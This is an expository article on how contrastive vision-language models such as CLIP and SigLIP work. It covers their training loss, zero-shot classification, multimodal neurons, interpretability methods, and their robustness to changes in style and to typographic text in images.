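# Abstraction and robustness in contrastive vision-language models

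## How contrastive vision-language models work, and what abstraction and robustness mean

A contrastive vision-language model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. The best-known such model is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, found by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Google DeepMind released SigLIP in 2023 and later a stronger multilingual family, described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). Developers use such models to sort and search images,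 to filter training data, and as the visual part of language models that accept images.

Contrastive models can give the same label to very different kinds of images, such as a photograph of a spider, a drawing of one and the printed word "spider". In 2021 OpenAI researchers suggested that this strength might also be a weakness, since CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. Testing that suggestion requires being clear about how the models work and what "abstraction" and "robustness" mean.

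### The shared space and the training loss

The image encoder maps a picture to a vector, called an embedding, and the text encoder maps a caption to an embedding with the same number of dimensions. Both encoders end with a linear map into the shared space and a rescaling to length 1, so every embedding is a point on a sphere in several hundred dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product $x \cdot y$.

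CLIP learns from batches. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N$ correct pairings and $N^2 - N$ wrong ones, and the task is to tell which caption goes with which picture. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of picture $i$ and $y_i$ the embedding of its caption. The loss, as Liang, Zhang and colleagues set it out in *Mind the Gap* (2022), is the average of two parts, one for choosing the caption given the picture and one for choosing the picture given the caption:

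$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right)$$

Each fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss falls as the probability of the correct partner rises. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the probabilities, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the model. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, because training otherwise became unstable. By the end of CLIP's training, the multiplier had reached that cap, with $\tau = 1/100$.

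The cosines in the following batch of three pairs are invented.

| | "a red apple" | "a pencil sketch of a dog" | "a sailing boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an apple | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Drawing of a dog | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Photograph of a boat | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Multiplying the top row by 100 gives 30, 22 and 20, and the softmax then gives the correct caption a probability of more than 99.9%. The top and bottom rows each add almost nothing to the loss. In the middle row the scores are 21, 26 and 27, so the correct caption gets 27% and the boat caption 73%. This row adds $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.3, and the average over the rows is 0.44. The loss is also computed down the columns, where the softmax compares the pictures for each caption. The average there is only 0.01, and the mean of the two averages gives a total loss of about 0.23. Nearly all of it comes from the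 drawing of the dog, so the next training step changes the weights of both encoders mainly to raise the drawing's similarity to the correct caption (0.26) and lower its similarity to the boat caption (0.27).

The models may be able to recognise a thing in many forms partly because people write "dog" under both photographs and drawings of dogs. Over many batches, both kinds of picture move towards captions that contain the word. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes the task much harder than picking one caption out of three. Such large batches also introduce some error, because the loss treats every caption except a picture's own as wrong, even if it belongs to another picture of the same breed of dog.

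*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's softmax with a sigmoid. The model decides separately whether each of the $N^2$ pairings is a match, so the loss for one pairing does not depend on the others in the batch. CLIP's softmax instead scores each caption relative to all the other captions in the batch.

In these models, an image and its caption are close only relative to other pairs, and their cosine similarity is modest. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of the sphere, with centres 0.82 apart, and called this the modality gap. *BiCLIP* (2026) reports that SigLIP has such a gap too. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that dataset builders who used CLIP to discard badly matched pairs from the web set the cosine threshold at 0.3 for LAION-400M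 and 0.28 for the English part of its successor.

The loss compares images only with texts, never with each other. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that it therefore doesn't enforce the usual expectation, given in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), that two images with similar descriptions should end up with similar features. Two images that each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the same caption can have any cosine similarity with each other from −0.82 to 1. A photograph and a drawing may both match "dog" best while their embeddings differ considerably, so matching the same label is weak evidence that the model represents them similarly.

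### Zero-shot classification

An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of categories from labelled examples, whereas a contrastive model can classify images without having such a list in advance. The user writes the candidate labels, the text encoder embeds each one, and the predicted label is the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on those labels as a set of categories.

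Take an invented case. A photograph has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of an apple", 0.24 with "a photo of a pear" and 0.20 with "a photo of a teapot". CLIP's scale of 100 turns these into 27, 24 and 20, and the softmax gives the apple

$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{24}+e^{20}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}+e^{-7}} \approx 0.95,$$

with about 5% for the pear and 0.1% for the teapot. The 95% rests on a difference of 0.03 in cosine, or less than two degrees of angle. If the pear's cosine rises from 0.24 to 0.28 and the others stay put, the answer flips and the pear has 73%. So a high probability can go with a narrow margin. It does not follow that the classifier is fragile: cosines between images and texts fill only a small part of the range from −1 to 1, and 0.03 may be a large step within that part. How far a given change to a picture moves the cosines is a matter for measurement.

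The wording of the labels also affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous, as with "crane" (bird or machine) or "boxer" (dog or athlete), and captions are rarely a single word. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name. Averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates added another 3.5 points. Their best CLIP model reached 76.2% without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network that was trained on them.

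The probabilities always add up to 100% over the labels on the list, even when none of them fits well. The model can therefore choose the label that matches a misleading word in a picture only if that label is on the list, and the same model may have very different error rates in two experiments with different lists. The same holds for SigLIP, because users typically apply a softmax over the candidate labels at this stage, although the model is trained without one.

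### Inside a transformer image encoder

CLIP's image encoder came in two designs. Five models used a ResNet, a convolutional network that builds up a representation of an image from local patterns. Three used a vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models.

A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches. CLIP's best model divides an image 336 pixels wide into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The model then places one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the picture, but collects information from the patches as it passes through the layers. The model maps the token's state after the last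 layer into the shared space to produce the image's embedding.

The model processes its input through a stack of layers, 24 in the ViT-Large size and 12 in ViT-Base. Each layer has two steps. The first is attention, in which several attention heads work in parallel (16 in ViT-Large). For every position, a head computes how much weight to give every other position and brings in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. This is how the content of a patch reaches the class token. In the second step, a small network called the MLP processes each position separately.

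Each step adds its result to the vector already in place. The final class token is therefore a sum, as *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) explains, building on work by Gandelsman and colleagues:

$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{l} c_{l,\text{MLP}} + \sum_{l,h,t} c_{l,h,t}$$

Here $c_{l,h,t}$ is the part of the embedding that comes from position $t$ through head $h$ in layer $l$. Researchers can use this sum to measure how much a single head contributes to an embedding, and can remove that contribution to see what changes. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) matched heads in the last four layers of a ViT-Large CLIP to short descriptions. The best descriptions for some heads were about places, and for others about the number of subjects in the picture. If particular heads carry the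 content of written words, the same method should find them.

### Abstraction

Abstraction means responding similarly to different depictions, symbols and words that stand for one concept. It can appear in a model's answers, as when the model labels a photograph, a cartoon and a statue of a dog all as "dog". It can also appear inside the model. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, drawing, symbol or written word.

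The definition joins two relations that people usually keep apart, depicting a thing and naming it. A drawing of an apple depicts an apple, and "apple" is nearly always an acceptable label for it. The written word "apple" refers to apples, but a sheet of paper with the word on it contains no fruit. A model that responds the same way to the drawing and the word captures a connection between them but may not distinguish a thing from its name. Whether that is an error depends on the task. Someone searching an archive for anything about apples may want the sheet of paper too, while a supermarket scale has to identify the item on it.

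### Four kinds of robustness

Robustness means keeping the right answer when the input changes in a particular way. A claim of robustness has to name the kind of change, because robustness to one kind does little to predict robustness to another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often brought little or no robustness to the differences between real collections of photographs. CLIP's robustness also varies with the kind of change. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on ten visual factors. The CLIP models did better on six, including shape, texture and colour, but worse when the object was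 in an unusual pose or only partly in view.

A distribution shift is a difference between training images and test images, such as photographs against sketches. Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test consists of unmodified images from another source, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images. Accuracy on the shifted test is a poor measure by itself, since better models tend to do better everywhere. Their remedy is effective robustness:

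$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the accuracies of model $f$ on the standard and the shifted test, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that a trend line through ordinary models predicts from the standard one. In an invented example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted test, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If the trend line predicts shifted accuracies of 68% and 80%, the first model has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = +7 points and the second 76 − 80 = −4 points, although the second is more accurate on both tests. Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes.

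A model is robust to text in the image if it still recognizes the object when the picture contains misleading words. In a typographic attack, someone adds such words on purpose to make the model answer with the text instead of the object. The attacker needs no access to the model and, in OpenAI's phrase, "no more technology than pen and paper". The added words are visible to anyone who looks at the picture.

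A spurious correlation is a link that holds in the training data but isn't part of the concept, such as the link between an animal and its usual background. Training encourages a model to use such links, because any feature that helps pick out the right caption lowers the loss. Zero-shot use gives partial protection, because a model that never trained on ImageNet cannot have learned correlations found only in ImageNet. Radford and colleagues caution that the model can still exploit correlations that the web and the test set share. A fair test has to break the link, for instance by showing the animal in an unexpected place.

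An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to cause an error and kept within a fixed size limit. In one of their settings, Taori and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. They searched for damaging changes with an optimisation procedure that uses the model's gradients.

The boundary between text errors and spurious correlations is debatable. Product names and products often appear together on the web, as cows and meadows do, so the misread apple could be seen as one more accidental association. But the word "iPod" stands for the device, while a meadow does not stand for a cow. If text errors are only accidental associations, better data or training should be able to remove them without harming the recognition of drawings and symbols, but this should be difficult if the errors come from abstraction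 itself.

### Three senses of trade-off

OpenAI made the stronger of these two suggestions when it announced the multimodal neurons in 2021. It wrote that CLIP's neurons "generalize across the literal and the iconic, which may be a double-edged sword". The phrase implies a trade-off between abstraction and robustness, which can mean at least three things.

It can mean a shared mechanism, in which the same parts of the network produce both the ability and the failure. The way to test this is to switch off the units or heads that respond to written words and check whether the model also gets worse at recognizing drawings and symbols.

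It can mean a correlation across models, in which models with more of the ability also show more of the failure. Testing for this requires many models and some care, because a larger model with more data might become both better at recognising sketches and more prone to text errors for unrelated reasons.

Or it can mean that removing the failure also takes away some of the ability or lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on images that nobody has tampered with. Taori and colleagues found a loss of this sort for a different failure. Models hardened against adversarial perturbations had, on average, 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of near-identical video frames. But the hardened ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without the hardening.

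A shared mechanism, a correlation across models and harm from repair are separate claims, and none guarantees the others. Even if the mechanism is shared, repair may do little harm to other abilities if further training can teach the network to tell a label from the object that carries it. Retraining on a narrow set of images may also damage unrelated abilities when no mechanism is shared. OpenAI's evidence in 2021 came from individual neurons and from pictures with added text, all within the CLIP family. It bears mainly on the shared mechanism, so the other two claims need separate evidence.

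## Neurons that respond to a concept in any form

In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported that single neurons in the human brain can respond to one particular person. They recorded from patients with epilepsy, using electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. OpenAI recounts that the most famous of these neurons responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. Quiroga later called such neurons concept cells.

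Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that behave similarly. One of them, the Spider-Man neuron, responds to photographs of spiders and of the costumed hero, to comic-book drawings and spider-themed icons, and to a picture of the word "spider". They contrasted it with a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to faces in photographs but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

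They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions. Language models tend to group words by topic. If CLIP's text encoder does this too, the image encoder has to develop visual counterparts of those topics to match pictures with captions. An experimental version of CLIP that was trained to predict text word by word, instead of with a contrastive loss, had similar features. This suggests that the abstraction comes more from learning with captions than from the contrastive loss.

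### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Goh and colleagues worked mainly on RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet-50 scaled up fourfold. A neuron is one channel of the last convolutional layer, with one value for each position on a coarse grid over the image. The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large set of images through the model and see which ones activate it most. A second method, feature visualization, creates an image by repeatedly adjusting its pixels along the gradient that raises the neuron's activation. The researchers also rendered English words as images and noted which words activated each neuron most.

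Feature visualization works poorly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture, because the result mixes them or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to recognise a theme, such as faces or text, from the activations of the lower layers, and used it to steer the visualization towards that theme. The same neuron then produces a face under the face theme and lettering under the text theme. Since the steering pushes the picture towards faces, a face in the result is only weak evidence that the neuron responds to faces, and researchers also need to check how it responds to real images.

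A neuron's top images can also mislead, because they show only the extreme end of its range. For a few neurons, the researchers sampled images at every level of activation, and a person sorted them into categories without seeing the levels. Of the roughly 650 images sorted for a Donald Trump neuron, more than 90% of those that activated it above 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump, while colleagues such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. An East Africa neuron responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are much more common, mostly reflected people's ethnicity. This method shows how many of the strongly activating images belong to a concept, but not how many images of the concept the neuron misses.

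The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from the last layer to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. They judged another 18% to be polysemantic, meaning that these neurons responded to several unrelated things, and could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

### Regions, emotions and written words

Region neurons respond to the country and city names, buildings, clothing and wildlife of one part of the world. Many also respond to the right area of an unlabeled world map. In RN50x4, the five most activating words were all geographic for 64 neurons (2.5%). Goh and colleagues estimate the total share of region neurons at about 4%, or up to 8% under a looser definition. Some region neurons also encode stereotypes.

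Dozens of neurons respond to emotions. The surprise neuron is active even when most of a face is hidden, and also responds to the written exclamation "OMG!". English has many more words for emotions than the model has emotion neurons, so the researchers asked which neurons each word draws on. They approximated the match between a picture and a text as

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{a^{\top} W\, t}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

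where $a$ lists the activations of the neurons, $t$ is the text's embedding and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given text, $Wt$ assigns a weight to every neuron. "Bored" turned out to be mainly a relaxed neuron plus a grumpy one, and "surprised" a celebration neuron plus a shock neuron. These recipes are tidier than the raw weights, because a sparse regression picked out the neurons and the researchers removed some by hand.

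They also tested the recipes by running the image encoder on a blank picture and raising the activation of the top neuron in each recipe. The score of the matching emotion word rose, so these neurons do affect the output. But a test on a blank picture cannot show how much CLIP relies on them when it classifies real photographs.

Pictures of single words give a cleaner test of abstraction, because they contain nothing except letters. Goh and colleagues fed such pictures to the image encoder and subtracted the average activations over pictures of 10,000 English words, so that the black letters and white background common to all the pictures would not make every pair seem similar. The nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "Nintendo", "Playstation" and "Console", and those of "Jesus" included "Christ" and "Gospel", although these words look different on the page. Spelling still matters, though,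 as the neighbours of "France" included both "Paris" and "Pairs". Analogies such as king − man + woman = queen worked in some cases, provided the researchers masked neurons that respond to spelling, such as a detector for "-ing".

The grouping by meaning also extends to other European languages. A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". The researchers found no response to the meaning of words in non-Latin scripts. Arabic or Japanese writing activated the neuron for the corresponding region, whatever the words meant.

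A few neurons per class carry enough information to identify many objects. Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier that used only about three neurons for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The right class was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. That accuracy is poor by modern standards but striking for so few neurons. Related classes shared neurons, so the same ones gave evidence for a magpie, an albatross and a bald eagle. Because the classifier learned its weights from ImageNet's labels, the result shows what information the neurons hold, but not whether CLIP relies on the same few in zero-shot classification.

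### Conjoined neurons and absent concepts

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are common in image models. One in Inception v1 responds to both cars and cat heads. In CLIP, the concepts often have a superficial similarity, and Goh and colleagues called neurons of this kind conjoined. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These are spelled similarly, but the neuron also responds to each concept in forms other than its written name.

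Goh and colleagues suggested that the overlap may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet distinguish the words, or that some words may still be hard to distinguish, for instance in very large type. They also suggested that sharing a neuron may let the model represent more concepts. They could not rule out coincidence, because any two concepts can appear in many forms and some of these will look alike by chance. Conjoined neurons complicate the idea of a neuron for a concept, because a neuron can respond to both words and photographs and still fail to distinguish a city, a country and a man's name.

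Many concepts have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons, often for related topics. San Francisco was harder to explain. CLIP could often identify the city in photographs taken by OpenAI's researchers, sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no neat sum of units, such as "California" and "city", that represented it. They suspected that the model stores the city as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated way. Finding such concepts requires methods that don't start from single neurons.

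### Attention heads described in words

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, examines attention heads instead of neurons. A head's contribution to the final embedding lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so a sentence can describe it.

They first looked for the parts that matter most in OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP. To switch off a part, they replaced its contribution with its average over many images, so it could no longer help tell images apart. Switching off all the MLPs at once lowered a ViT-Large model's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Switching off the early attention layers also did little harm, which left the 64 heads of the last four attention layers.

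The TextSpan algorithm starts from a pool of 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it collects the head's contributions to the embeddings of many images and picks the sentence whose direction explains the most variation among them. It then removes that direction from the contributions and the remaining sentences, and repeats the search. With 60 sentences per head, and every other part of the embedding held at its average, the model still reached 72.77% accuracy, so the sentences capture most of the information required for this task. Using common English words or random directions instead gave lower accuracy.

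Some heads deal with a single property, such as colour, texture, shape or letters. The top descriptions for a counting head include "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen", so the head seems to handle both quantities of things and the names of numbers. But a head for all numbers is much broader than a neuron for one character. The descriptions also show only how the head's output varies, so they do not prove that written and depicted numbers produce the same output.

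Gandelsman and colleagues tested the labels causally by switching off heads. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that show water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. Models often classify the bird by the background, so the usual measure is accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds on land. The researchers switched off the heads whose descriptions concerned places and compared the result with the best of five attempts at switching off ten random heads.

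| Worst-group accuracy with | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all heads on | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| ten random heads off | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| place heads off | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The place heads clearly influence how these models classify birds, though the gain from removing them is small in the largest model. Removing heads at random also improved ViT-L-14 by ten points, so only part of its 25-point gain is evidence that the labels are right.

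The method covers only direct contributions to the final embedding, so it misses the effect an early layer has by changing a later layer's input. Some heads also have no clear role. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six models from OpenAI and OpenCLIP and found that the larger ones were generally easier to interpret.

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied the idea to the ResNet models. In these models, the last neurons feed into a final attention layer that combines the grid positions into one embedding, so each neuron affects the embedding through several heads. The paper treats each neuron-head pair as a separate unit. In RN50x16, a larger relative of Goh and colleagues' model, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7% when each pair's contribution was replaced with movement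 along a single direction. Doing the same for whole neurons lowered accuracy to 66.9%, which suggests that a single neuron can push the embedding in more than one direction. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its pairing with one head responded most to butterflies on clothing. Splitting neurons this way reduces the mixing of concepts, but many pairs were still polysemantic.

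### Sparse autoencoders

If a concept such as San Francisco is a direction across many neurons, researchers need a way to find that direction without specifying the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders are designed to do this, on the assumption that a layer can represent many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It turns an activation vector $v$ into a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. In the simplest version,

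$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}f + b, \qquad L = \lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k f_k$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss $L$ penalises errors in the rebuilt vector $\hat v$, and the second penalises active features. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. As a hypothetical example, the vector for a crashed car in snow might become 4 times an "accident" direction plus 2 times a "snow" direction, with all other features at zero.

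In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on a ViT-Base CLIP had 300 to 700 active features per image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in similar autoencoders for the language model GPT-2.

Some features do resemble multimodal neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on a ViT-Base CLIP. One feature responds to photographs of car accidents and crashed planes, and to cartoons of crashes. Another responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The researchers searched for the same concepts in DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. The closest match they found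 to the Brazil feature responded most strongly to lamps.

Stevens and colleagues conclude that language supervision produces this abstraction, which agrees with Goh and colleagues' explanation. Their evidence is a set of examples found by inspection. They also started from concepts that CLIP had and looked for them in DINOv2, which favours CLIP. The comparison makes their conclusion plausible, but it doesn't measure how common such features are in either model.

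Judging thousands of features requires a score, and some scores can penalize abstract features. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other. In each layer they tested of a ViT-Large CLIP, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best feature from an autoencoder of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86, and much wider autoencoders reached 1.00. They also asked 71 people which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. But they measured similarity with DINOv2, so a feature that responds to spiders, a man in a costume and the word "spider" might score badly because it is abstract.

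*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compares several scores on 27 combinations of autoencoder, dataset and image model, with SigLIP among the three image models. It adds a test in which a language model reads captions of image patches, guesses what a feature stands for, and uses that guess to predict the feature's activation on other images. All the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but the average correlation between predicted and real activations never exceeded 0.44. The scores designed to measure interpretability also did not agree with each other. Some of the failures may be due to the test, since captions lose visual detail. Still, accurate reconstruction does not prove that the features correspond to human concepts.

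Interventions avoid part of this problem because they measure what a feature does to the output. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Pach and colleagues altered features in the CLIP encoder of LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. They gave it a blank white picture and asked for a love poem, which turned into a poem about pencils as they raised a "pencil" feature. They then raised other features one at a time while asking LLaVA to describe a picture in one word. They tested 1,000 features with the blank picture and ten with ImageNet photographs. With both kinds of picture, the average similarity between that word and the images that best activate the feature rose from 0.21 to 0.26. For comparison, the average similarity is 0.28 between pictures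 and their correct class names, and 0.19 for random pairs.

Most features have no such clear effect. Joseph and colleagues raised features to a very high value and measured how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. They counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1, roughly the score for dividing all the probability evenly among ten words. Of 12,000 features in one late layer, 1,322 were steerable, and about 100 moved all the probability to one word. Features below the threshold had little effect or spread the probability widely, perhaps because they work only in combination or because the list lacked the right word. Features could promote about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with 50 for the original neurons in an equal fraction of the layer. Much of that advantage comes from the autoencoder having many more units, since the share of steerable units was similar in both.

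These experiments show that some features can change an answer in the direction of their label, but not that one feature carries a concept in all its forms. Blue feathers are a visual property, and the pencil test adds a concept to the model without testing how the model recognises a pencil in a drawing or a written word. To find evidence for a shared mechanism, researchers would have to switch off a unit such as the Spider-Man neuron and measure separately how this affects recognition of the concept in photographs, drawings and written words.

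## Recognition across changes of style and source

If a model responds similarly to photographs and drawings of the same thing, it should stay accurate when the test pictures change in style. In 2021, CLIP stayed accurate across such changes far better than earlier models. OpenAI's announcement page, *CLIP*, compares a ViT-Large CLIP with a ResNet-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels. The two tie on ImageNet, but CLIP is ahead on five other tests that use ImageNet's categories.

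| Test | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | photographs from the original collection | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, collected in a similar way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | art and other renditions of 200 categories | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
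| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because pictures chosen for being hard for a ResNet-50 will also be hard for a closely related model. The other figures are roughly right. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) re-ran the public CLIP model and got a few scores that differed from OpenAI's by as much as 6%, which is small compared with gaps of 35 points or more.

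Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch change the style of depiction. ObjectNet consists of photographs, yet CLIP leads by 40 points there too. Being able to match drawings with photographs can hardly explain that lead, so CLIP must have some other advantage.

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on another test beyond what the trend line through ordinary ImageNet models predicts from its ImageNet accuracy. Because the two models tie on ImageNet, the gap between them on another test roughly measures CLIP's effective robustness. If the ResNet-101 lies on the trend line for ImageNet Sketch, CLIP's effective robustness there is 60.2 − 25.2 = 35 points.

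### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from the ResNet in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the use of language in training, the text prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. For the number of images, it relied on earlier work by Taori and colleagues and others, who had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. It tested the other four in new experiments.

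To isolate the effect of language, they needed images with both captions and class labels, so they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on the photographs and this text with CLIP's loss, and another on the same photographs and their class labels. Both followed roughly the same robustness trend, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness. However, the caption-trained model reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet Sketch, so this experiment had little chance of revealing any benefit of language for recognizing drawings.

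Fang and colleagues also experimented with YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP more robust than ImageNet models. They started with a vision transformer trained on the images alone using SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it to classify the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, close to CLIP's 37.9% and 19.9%. This shows that CLIP's robustness does not require a text encoder, but words may still play a part, since the labels came from simple word matching in the captions.

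The contrastive loss did not explain the gain in robustness either. SimCLR and similar methods gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet images. In over a hundred experiments, changing the prompts raised effective robustness only when it lowered accuracy.

That last effect is an artefact of the measure. If the ResNet-101 guessed at random on 59% of all pictures, its accuracy would drop to about 31% on ImageNet and 10% on ImageNet Sketch. The model that learned from Flickr captions has about the same ImageNet accuracy but only 2.7% on sketches, so the ResNet would look more robust despite the random guessing. Effective robustness is therefore most informative when the models have similar accuracy.

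Fang and colleagues concluded that the kinds of images in the training data almost entirely determine CLIP's robustness. In their view, language helps indirectly, because web pictures often come with text and developers can therefore collect a much more varied set of images than they could label consistently by hand.

Feuer and colleagues surveyed more than 200 trained models, calling a model robust if it had at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under distribution shift. Only three models met this standard for natural shifts, in which the researchers included sketches: the ViT-Large CLIP and two similar models from Google, ALIGN and BASIC. All three learned contrastively from images with text, so language seems to help. But each also learned from at least 400 million web images, and a survey cannot separate these two causes as a controlled experiment can.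 No model met the standard for artificial changes such as blur, noise and compression. Under these changes CLIP kept 68% of its accuracy, while an EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained without language supervision, kept 82%.

### Removing look-alikes and drawings from the training data

Varied training data can help because it teaches general features, or because it contains pictures like those in the test. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch pictures in LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images. ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches without a close counterpart in the training data to 69% on sketches with a duplicate.

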